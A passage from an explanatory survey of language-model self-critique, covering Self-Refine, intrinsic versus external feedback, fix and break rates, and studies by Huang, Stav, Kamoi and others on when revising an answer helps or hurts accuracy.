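# Self-critique without external feedback: when a language model can improve its own answers, and when it needs outside signals or memory

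## How a model reviews and revises its own answer

A large language model produces its answer one piece of text at a time, and its first attempt is often not the best it can do. Self-critique is a way to try for a better answer without retraining the model. The user, or a program acting for the user, gives the answer back to the same model, asks what is wrong with it, and then asks for a new version that addresses the criticism. In its simplest form, the technique uses no outside information about whether the answer was right.

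Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, trace the idea of self-correction to the hypothesis that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", which will seem plausible to anyone who has proofread a letter. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) questioned the idea in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asking why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the correct answer the first time.

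### The Self-Refine loop

The best-known version of the procedure comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does three jobs, each with its own prompt: it writes a draft, criticises the draft, and rewrites it in the light of the criticism. Each prompt includes a few worked examples, so the model has samples of useful criticism in front of it before it writes any. In plain notation:

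```
draft:     y0      = M(p_gen, x)
critique:  fb_t    = M(p_fb, x, y_t)
rewrite:   y_(t+1) = M(p_refine, x, y0, fb0, ..., y_t, fb_t)
```

Here M is the model, x is the task, and each p is the prompt for one job. The letter t counts the rounds from zero, y_t is the draft at round t, and fb_t is the feedback on that draft. The brackets mean that a program joins the pieces end to end and sends them to the model as one text.

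One example in *Self-Refine* is a request for code that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The first draft (y0) loops through the numbers and adds each to a running total, which is correct but slow. The critique (fb0) is that the loop is brute force and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better. The rewrite (y1) computes the formula in a single line. For N equal to a million, this replaces a million additions with one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

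The critique worked because it identified the faulty part and proposed a change that the next step could carry out. Madaan and colleagues ask for feedback that is "specific" and "actionable" in this way. A comment such as "improve the efficiency of the code" is neither specific nor actionable.

After each critique, the program can stop if it has reached a fixed number of rounds or if the critique contains a signal, such as a score, that the model found nothing more to fix. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds in their experiments. The draft takes one call to the model and each full round takes two more, so a run of four full rounds takes nine calls, compared with one for a plain answer.

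The loop normally returns the last draft, which may not be the best. When the task was to invent an acronym, quality went up and down between rounds. In one run, the model scored its four attempts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For that task, the program instead returned the highest-scoring attempt, which helps only to the extent that the model's scores are accurate.

Some versions skip the written critique and ask the model to reread the question and its answer, then write a revised answer. Kamoi and colleagues call this direct refinement.

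### What the loop keeps and what it discards

When the model rewrites its answer, in the third line of the algorithm, its prompt contains every earlier draft and critique. Madaan and colleagues include this history so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. In the second line, where the model critiques the latest draft, it doesn't see the earlier drafts or critiques, so it can raise the same complaint twice.

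The model retains nothing from this process after it delivers the answer, because the drafts and critiques existed only as text in a prompt and didn't change its weights, the numbers set by training. If another user asks for the same summing code an hour later, the model may well write the slow loop again and need a new critique to find the formula.

Language models ordinarily retain nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, describes the service as stateless, meaning the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. A beta feature can hold a conversation on Anthropic's side, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request.

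When critics object that Self-Refine discards feedback, they mean that it keeps its history only while working on a single input. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), whose own agents keep notes from one attempt to the next, lists Self-Refine as a method without memory, even though Self-Refine's prompt grows with every round. From here on, "memory" means whatever survives to the next attempt. Losing the history doesn't matter for a single request, since the model no longer needed the critique of the summing code once it had produced the fast version.

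### Where the feedback comes from

So far, only the model itself has evaluated its answers. Huang and colleagues named this intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision that relies only on the model's own abilities, without any outside signal. External feedback is information about the output from outside the model. Kamoi and colleagues list many sources, including code interpreters, proof assistants, web searches and human comments.

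Suppose someone asks a model for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the first draft returns "yes" for every year divisible by four. In the intrinsic loop, the model gets the draft back with a request to find faults. Because "every fourth year" is the rule most people remember and most text repeats, the model may well reply that the code is short, clear and correct, in which case the loop stops with a wrong answer.

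A unit test can be added to this loop. It is code that calls the function with an input whose correct answer is already known. Here, the test checks that the function does not count 1900 as a leap year. The function returns "yes", so the test fails, and the next prompt includes that failure instead of the model's own assessment. The model adds an exception for years divisible by 100, the test passes, and the loop ends.

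The source of fb_t and the rule for stopping have both changed in the algorithm, and the two changes matter equally. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends giving the agent a check it can run, because otherwise "looks done" is its only signal for when to stop.

A failed test gives a model new information about its code, while showing it the same broken code again does not. İşcan (2026) draws this distinction in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, which treats a generated program as a conjecture and a failed test as a counterexample to it.

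The leap-year function is still wrong. It now returns "no" for 2000, which was a leap year because it is divisible by 400, but the one test didn't cover that year. External feedback can't reveal errors that the check behind it doesn't cover. İşcan therefore counted a program as repaired only if it also passed a second set of tests that were not in the prompt.

It also matters who wrote the test. If the model writes its own, running the code provides external information about what the function returns, but the expected answer still comes from the model. A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year can make the same mistake in the function and the test, so the function passes. A program or model that judges whether an answer is correct is called a verifier, whether or not its judgement is independent of the answer.

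### The four outcomes of a revision

When an answer is clearly right or wrong, a revision can correct a wrong answer, make a right answer wrong, keep a right answer right, or leave a wrong answer wrong. The last outcome includes replacing one wrong answer with another.

Two rates summarise this. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the accuracy of the first drafts, then

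accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

and revision pays only when (1 − a)f is larger than ab. A good model therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose. If 90% of first drafts are right and revision mends half of the rest, a break rate of about 5.6% is enough to cancel the whole gain.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted the four outcomes for five models that received no outside signal. Three of their results show how much the net effect can vary. The first is on SAT, puzzles that ask for values that make a logical formula true. The second is on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and the third is on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The figures are percentages of all questions.

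| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right kept | Wrong kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 12.75 | 13.25 | 21.75 | 52.25 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 71.5 | 13.5 | 20.0 |

On Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, Claude Haiku corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers without making any of its right answers wrong. This is probably because checking a proposed solution is easy even when finding one is hard.

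In the other two rows, the model with the worse rates is the one that improved. DeepSeek broke 63% of its right answers on the exam, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku on BBEH had a slightly higher fix rate (about 20% against 17%) and a much lower break rate (38%), yet its accuracy fell by half a point. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. On an exam that hard, some of the right first answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a second pass loses about as easily as it finds new ones.

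The same formula explains why an experiment's design can determine its result in advance. An oracle label is the known right answer, which the experimenter uses to decide when revision stops. After each draft, the program compares the answer with the label, and if they match, the model gets no chance to change it. The break rate is therefore zero, so accuracy cannot fall, and even a model that picked a new multiple-choice option at random would appear to improve. Huang and colleagues also object that someone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask the model. A unit test also stops the loop on success, but a programmer can write one before any correct program exists, so it is available in real work.

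### Tasks with more than one step

The summing code and leap year examples are both single-turn tasks, in which the model gives one answer and nothing carries over. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes such a task as a decision problem with a horizon of one. It starts from a single state, the prompt, and ends when the model responds.

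A sequential decision task takes many steps, and each action changes what the model can see or do next. The agent is a language model together with the program that carries out its actions. At step t, the world is in state s_t, and the agent sees only part of that state, the observation o_t. The agent then picks an action a_t, and the world moves to a new state s_(t+1) with probability P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t).

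One household task in ALFWorld, a text simulation that researchers often use, is to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. The agent has to find a mug without knowing which cupboard it is in, carry it to the fridge, chill it, and take it to the machine. An early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

Like an agent's task, a refinement loop has several steps, but each step only produces text. Zhang and colleagues distinguish text, which doesn't change the environment, from actions, which query a tool or change the environment. A model can fix a bad draft by replacing it, but an agent that has put the wrong object in a machine has to notice the mistake and take the object out.

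A trial is one complete attempt at such a task, and a trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and observations during that trial. When a trial fails, the experimenter resets the environment, so the mug is back in its cupboard, and the agent starts again with only the information it was set up to keep.

During a trial, the trajectory serves the same purpose as earlier drafts and critiques in Self-Refine. It stays in the context window, the text a model can read at once, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) compares to human working memory. Carrying anything into the next trial requires a separate store. Reflexion's store holds lessons, the model's own written explanations of why earlier trials went as they did. Other stores hold raw trajectories, or standing instructions such as those in the file Claude Code reads at the start of every session.

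A mistaken critique can do more harm when the model stores it as a lesson, because the lesson comes back in every later trial. In a single-turn task, it can spoil only one answer. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, found agents that kept acting on false lessons even though each reset showed them the correct task again.

### The two disputes

The first dispute is whether self-critique improves a single answer when no outside signal is available. Kamoi and colleagues point out that researchers have often conflated three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer by its own abilities alone, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the result is better than other uses of the same amount of computation would produce. The last comparison is usually with self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the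 most common answer is chosen, with no critique. Evidence that a model can repair code after a failed test bears on the second question but not the first.

The second dispute is about whether an agent should start each trial fresh, reread the raw record of the last one, or rely on lessons it wrote for itself. Most of the disagreement is about how often an agent can correctly explain why it just failed a task.

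## The case that a model can improve an answer with no outside signal

Huang and colleagues ask why the first answer wasn't already right. Defenders of self-critique can reply that writing an answer and reviewing one are different tasks, so a model may fail at the first and still succeed at the second. The model may also do better because it spends longer on the problem.

### Why a second look might help

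Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Wei gives the example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. If the same is true for a language model, it can propose an answer, notice that the answer breaks a rule, and try again without outside help. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of how well models judge solutions, also starts from the premise that checking is often easier than solving.

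Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but not always. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does. Sudoku is a favorable example for the argument because people design puzzles to have solutions that are easy to check.

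Wei was also writing mainly about training, where something more reliable than the model can check its answers. In a self-critique loop, the model has to check its own. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares how well models produce facts with how well they verify them. It notes that work on self-correction assumes models are better at verifying, and that this assumption is fragile when the verifier makes mistakes.

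A draft can also fall short because the request has many requirements. Suppose a user wants a product description that stays under 80 words, mentions the warranty, avoids the word "premium", ends with a question, and meets four other requirements. A model that meets each requirement nine times in ten will meet all eight only 43% of the time, if the misses are independent. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested models on coding requests with extra instructions attached and found a similarly steep drop. With three or more instructions, most of the advanced models followed all of them less than half the time. Newer models still miss many requirements that a second pass could fix. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test built from long conversations with many constraints, models met only 37.5% of the individual constraints on average.

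A model reviewing the product description can check the requirements one at a time, which it couldn't do while writing. But the measured benefit is modest. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that self-correction let models handle one or two more constraints before their success rate collapsed. This gain is useful because even the strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, but taking the best of five retries helped about as much.

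*LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), an older paper, suggests that the obstacle is noticing a missed requirement. The model seemed much better at repairing one that had been pointed out. Plain Self-Refine raised the share of fully satisfied instructions by 0.4 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.6 on another. On the first benchmark, the share fell by 1.6 points when the model split each request into a checklist and judged every item itself. It rose by 3.7 points when a critic trained for the job used the same kind of checklist.

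One argument is that a second pass gives the model more computation, which can help even if the model is a poor critic. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, and its first attempt almost always used nearly all of them. Asking it to review and improve its work gave it more tokens to reason with, and the proofs got noticeably better at that step, before any formal criticism.

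Huang and Yang then had the same model check the proof line by line and list its faults, separating outright errors from steps that lacked justification. The model could review this list and remove false complaints before rewriting the proof. The cycle repeated until the proof passed five checks in a row or the program abandoned the attempt. The model had no web search, code or other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. Without the procedure, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, even though each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected the one it rated highest.

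This is about the strongest evidence for intrinsic self-correction. Huang and Yang didn't use equal amounts of computation for the two sides of the comparison, since they ran their procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution, and they didn't measure how often the checker was right. But MathArena, a group that evaluates models on mathematics competitions, later ran the same procedure on a university contest, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without it.

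### Self-Refine's results in 2023

Much of the early optimism about self-critique came from Self-Refine. Madaan and colleagues tested their loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. Each cell below gives the score of the first draft, then the score after refinement.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | % of comparisons won | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
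| Reversing a review's sentiment | % of comparisons won | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | % of comparisons won | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Making code readable | % of variables well named | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
| Writing with 20–30 set words | % coverage | 28.0 / 37.0 | 44.0 / 67.0 | 15.0 / 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | % of programs optimised | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
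| School mathematics | % solved | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |

The first three rows show how often GPT-4 preferred the draft and how often it preferred the refined version when it compared the two. The change from 25.4 to 74.6 in dialogue therefore means that the refined reply won about three comparisons in four. On sentiment reversal with GPT-4, the refined review won 36.2% of comparisons, the draft won 3.8%, and the other 60% were ties. Madaan and colleagues' headline figure, an average improvement of about 20 points, mixes these vote shares with ordinary scores. GPT-4 also judged which variable names were good.

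Human judges also preferred the refined version to the draft, by 75% to 21% on sentiment and by 48% to 20% on dialogue. The judges were the researchers, but they didn't know which method had produced which text.

The constrained-writing row shows the simplest case of the argument from unmet requirements. The model had to write text that included a long list of given words, and a second pass could look for the missing ones and add them. GPT-4's score, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste, tripled.

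Scores on school-level math word problems barely changed. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good". A wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one, so the model had nothing to act on. When the program used oracle labels to identify the wrong answers, GPT-3.5's score rose by 4.8 points, so the model could fix some mistakes it hadn't detected.

To test whether the criticism caused the improvement, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with vague remarks, then asked for rewrites with no criticism at all. On code speed, ChatGPT optimised 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none. Its first drafts had reached 23.9%, so asking for a rewrite without criticism helped little. On sentiment reversal, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0. On acronyms, with GPT-3.5, the scores fell less sharply, from 56.4 to 54.0 to 48.0.

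Most of the gain on code speed came in the first round, which raised the average across the models from 22.0 to 27.0. Two more rounds raised it only to 28.8. Constrained writing kept improving for longer, from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds.

When refinement failed, the cause was usually bad feedback. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in code and mathematics and found that the feedback misidentified the error's location in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model misapply a good suggestion. Human judges also preferred one refined answer even when it was compared with four fresh ChatGPT drafts. Critics have since objected to Self-Refine's prompts and to comparisons that give refinement more computation.

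### A broader test on newer models

Stav and colleagues tested their five models on six benchmarks, choosing tasks where they thought a second pass had a fair chance of improving the answer. On some tasks, the model could check its answer against explicit rules. On others, it might gain from reasoning again, or from a second opinion on a choice with no single right answer.

For the SAT logic puzzles and three word games, the model answered, then received the question and its answer again and kept or changed that answer. For BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, it wrote a separate critique before revising. The table gives scores for the first and final answers. BBEH has two rows because Stav and colleagues scored its short-answer and multiple-choice questions separately.

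| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (%) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answer (%) | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
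| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Hangman (%) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Wordle (0 to 1) | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Codenames (at most 3) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 cases, and 19 of those rises were statistically significant. This is evidence against the blanket claim that models can't improve their own answers. Revision was especially effective on SAT, where it removed between 46% and 100% of each model's errors.

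Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, although it changed almost none of its guesses.

Fix rates and break rates show why SAT is different. The next table gives both rates, in that order, calculated from Stav and colleagues' counts for the tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
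|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 50% / 6% | 74% / 0% | 68% / 1% | 58% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| BBEH, short answer | 15% / 24% | 14% / 24% | 22% / 7% | 24% / 25% | 9% / 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 12% / 35% | 20% / 38% | 11% / 8% | 27% / 23% | 25% / 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% / 63% | 12% / 77% | 17% / 63% | 19% / 52% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, every model corrected about half or more of its wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models, including DeepSeek, changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, which looks much more like answering again than like finding mistakes.

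Part of the BBEH gains may also come from letting the model reason in writing. The first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. A better first prompt could have allowed this too. Humanity's Last Exam is a fairer test in this respect, since its first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved there, but only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite improved significantly.

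Gemini Pro, the strongest model, gained the least on most of the reasoning questions, improving by 1.1 to 1.4 points on BBEH and the exam. (The column combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through, and Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam, Hangman and Wordle.) Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model leaves less to fix, or that it already corrects itself while reasoning towards its first answer. If the second explanation is right, a separate critique step will matter less as models improve, even though self-correction, in the broad sense that includes this reasoning, is working well.

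Claude Haiku had the clearest failure, on Codenames. In this version of the game, the model sees six words and gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three targets and away from three decoys. Each target the partner guesses earns a point, and each decoy loses one. When asked to review its clues, Claude Haiku changed 98.7% of them, and its average score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889. Changing nearly every clue is a bad sign, since some of the originals must have been good, but a high revision rate doesn't always mean a lower score. Gemini Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved.

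### Why a logic puzzle is easier to check than a film recommendation

Stav and colleagues tested the argument from easy checking more directly on BBEH, which contains 23 kinds of task. They had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy each task's answers were to verify and how much reasoning the task took. The rank correlation with the average gain from self-correction was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean that the ratings and the gains put the tasks in the same order. The models' initial accuracy on a task had almost no relation to the gain (0.05).

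One of the study's SAT puzzles shows how an answer can be easier to check than to find. It has 19 true-or-false variables, which give 524,288 possible assignments, and 40 clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its terms is true. Finding an assignment that satisfies all 40 clauses can take a long search. The model can check a proposed assignment with at most 160 look-ups, because no clause has more than four terms.

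Suppose the draft makes x14 and x19 both false. The first clause requires at least one of them to be true, so it fails, and the model can tell from the clause which variables it could change. Making x14 true repairs the first clause but may break the 25th, which requires at least one of x14, x15 and x17 to be false. The model can detect that by checking the list again. If the original assignment was right, all 40 clauses hold and an accurate check finds nothing to fix, which would explain the very low break rates.

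Now suppose a question lists four films that someone enjoyed and asks which of five others they would like best. The draft picks a thriller, and the question contains no clause that the model could check this answer against. The model can weigh the five films again, but it would be repeating the same judgement with the same knowledge. If it now prefers a comedy, it has no way to tell which choice is better. On BBEH's film recommendation task, which the judges rated among the hardest to verify and among those needing the least reasoning, self-correction lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average.

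The pattern is loose, however. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, had the largest gain, 16.2 points, despite a verifiability rating of 36 out of 100. Their reasoning rating was 97, so a second attempt at the deduction probably helped more than checking did. The link with verifiability was also weak for two of the five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the ratings are themselves estimates by language models.

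A model may check an answer badly even when the answer is easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. One round of Self-Refine lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.8% to 25.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 84.7% to 52.0%, though it raised GPT-4o's from 17.3% to 33.7%. The SAT prompt in Stav and colleagues' study told the model to go through every clause, and instructions of that kind may affect the result as much as the choice of puzzle does.

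Wan and colleagues got much better results by having the model write a structured description of the task between attempts instead of a critique. The description listed the variables, the constraints and the type of problem, and the model used it to answer again. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on sorting words. Models that already reasoned at length gained less. For example, o3-mini's average over five tasks rose from 73% to 78%.

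Stav and colleagues didn't test revision against sampling several answers with the same amount of compute. Wan and colleagues did compare their method with self-consistency, and it generally matched or beat self-consistency with three and five samples. The two methods didn't use equal compute, because each round of revision takes two calls to the model, so five rounds take eleven calls including the first answer. But a version that summarised the problem in a similar number of steps did considerably worse, so the extra calls can't account for the whole gain.

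All of these tests differ greatly from some of the work people ask models to revise. Stav and colleagues left out long-form writing, summarising and programming, and Wan and colleagues used puzzles and competition mathematics. For open-ended writing, the main evidence here is still the preference votes from Self-Refine in 2023.

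## The case that useful feedback must come from outside

When a model reviews its own answer, it uses the same weights and the same question it used to write the answer. It has no new test result, document or second opinion. Sceptics of self-critique conclude that the review can't contain new evidence about whether the answer is right, and that a useful correction has to start from something outside the model.

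The draft y0 depends on the question x, the model M and the random choices the model makes while sampling. The critique fb0 depends on those things and on y0, so its only connection to the right answer is through x and M, which were both already available when the model wrote the draft.

Huang and colleagues also give a reason to expect self-critique to make answers worse. If the model is well trained and the first prompt is good, its first response should already be close to the best it can give to that prompt. A request for criticism adds to that prompt, and the model then responds to both together. If the request contains nothing useful about the question, its main effect may be to push the model away from its best answer.

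Suppose someone asks a model what year a minor novelist was born, and it answers 1871 based on a vague association. Telling it to check its answer gives it nothing to check against, so it can only repeat 1871 or guess again. Since 1871 was its best guess, any other year is less likely to be right.

### Evidence and computation

The argument is about evidence and leaves out what more computation can do. The number 8,051 is all the information needed to determine whether it is prime, but few people can tell at a glance. Someone who guesses "prime" and then tries one divisor after another will eventually find that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and correct their answer without outside help.

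A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so it may not have worked out everything that follows from a draft. Its first answer may be the best it can give with that much computation and still be worse than what it could find with more.

This reply doesn't apply to the novelist's birth year, because thinking can't produce a fact the model never learned. For questions like the one about 8,051, the argument fails in principle, and whether self-review helps in practice has to be tested. A model told to review its answer might work out the consequences of what it already knows, or it might just guess again. Even if it does work them out, the same computation might help more if used another way.

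### What Huang and colleagues found in 2023

Huang and colleagues chose three sets of questions on which earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. GSM8K has school-level math word problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. For HotpotQA, the model had to recall those facts without looking anything up.

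The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version of the experiment, the program used oracle labels to decide whether to keep an answer, as the earlier researchers had done. In the other, the model decided for itself. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested with labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | First answer | With oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
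|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
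| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

With labels, every score rose. Without them, every model finished below where it had started.

Random guessing could produce most of the largest gain with labels. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a program that is told when an answer is wrong, and then picks at random among the options it hasn't tried, will correct about half of the wrong answers within two rounds. This would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

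GPT-4's drop in accuracy on GSM8K has a lot to do with its high starting score. It first answered 191 of 200 problems correctly, so revising its answers could fix at most nine but could make any of the other 191 wrong. After self-correction, 178 were correct.

The wording of the request probably made things worse. For mathematics and common sense, the prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that the answer has problems. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. On review, it generated a claim that it had made a mistake and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

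A correction could succeed even when the critique behind it was wrong. In another problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5's first answer subtracted that quarter twice. Its review identified the 0.75 as the error, although the question had given that figure, but the new answer was correct.

Huang and colleagues also tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. With the best of them, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a point lower than its first answers on both sets, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2 lost at least 20 points with every prompt. Better wording could therefore prevent most of the damage to the stronger model, but it didn't raise its score.

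All of these models are now old, and more recent tests by Stav and colleagues count against the flat claim in the paper's title, though the title ends with "yet", which allows for later improvement. The paper's two other criticisms hold up better because they are about how researchers measure gains.

### Debate, voting and better first prompts

Reviewing an answer takes several model calls, which could instead be used to generate new answers. Huang and colleagues compared these two uses for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, where a single answer from the model was right 76.7% of the time.

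One round of debate, which uses six answers in total, raised the score to 83.2%. A second round, which brought the total to nine answers, scored 83.0%. Self-consistency, which takes a vote among answers without any discussion, scored 85.3% with six answers and 88.2% with nine. Debate beat a single answer, most likely because it combined several attempts, but voting combined them better.

Comparing methods by the number of answers they generate even favors those that use criticism, because it ignores the text that a program must resend every round if it keeps its history. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* that the total amount of resent text grows with the square of the number of rounds. By the fifteenth round, the model has reprocessed earlier attempts 105 times, whereas 15 independent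 samples require no reprocessing.

The other criticism is that, in Self-Refine's constrained-writing task, the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use every given word. The feedback step then asked which words were missing, and the second pass seemed to catch them. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the words.

GPT-3.5's first drafts then covered 81.8% of the words. With the original prompts, self-correction had raised coverage from 53.0% to only 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues applied the original critique loop to the better drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%, and the process used seven calls instead of one. Most of the apparent benefit of self-critique had come from telling the model what the task was after it had already written a draft. The better drafts still left out nearly a fifth of the words, but the loop failed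 to catch these omissions, which a competent check could have found.

### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues turned objections like these into a checklist for researchers. A study of whether a model can correct itself unaided must not use oracle labels, and it must use the same model and the same information for the draft and the revision. It must also start from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning drafts the model wrote with a strong prompt and all the information that later steps could use. A study that claims its method beats others must also compare them using similar amounts of computation.

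They recommend measuring the feedback directly too, for example by how often it detects an error. A better final answer doesn't prove that the criticism was accurate, as the gift bag example shows.

Outside feedback must also give the model information it couldn't have obtained before writing its first draft. RARR, a method that searches the web to find mistakes in an answer, fails this requirement because the model could have searched before drafting. Running code on a test meets it, since there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. Self-Refine fails it on some tasks because the worked examples in its first prompt didn't match the task, while those in its later prompts did.

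By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to 2024 in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks whose answers break into separate parts. For example, after listing politicians born in New York, a model can check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born. Chain-of-verification (CoVe) works this way. The model may give the correct birthplace when answering only that question, even if it wrongly listed the person.

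Stav and colleagues' later results meet the condition about labels but not the one about cost.

### Comparisons of cost since 2025

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested a range of self-correction methods on seven question sets and averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine raised the average on all six sets where they used it, with gains from 1.1 points on CommonSenseQA to 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

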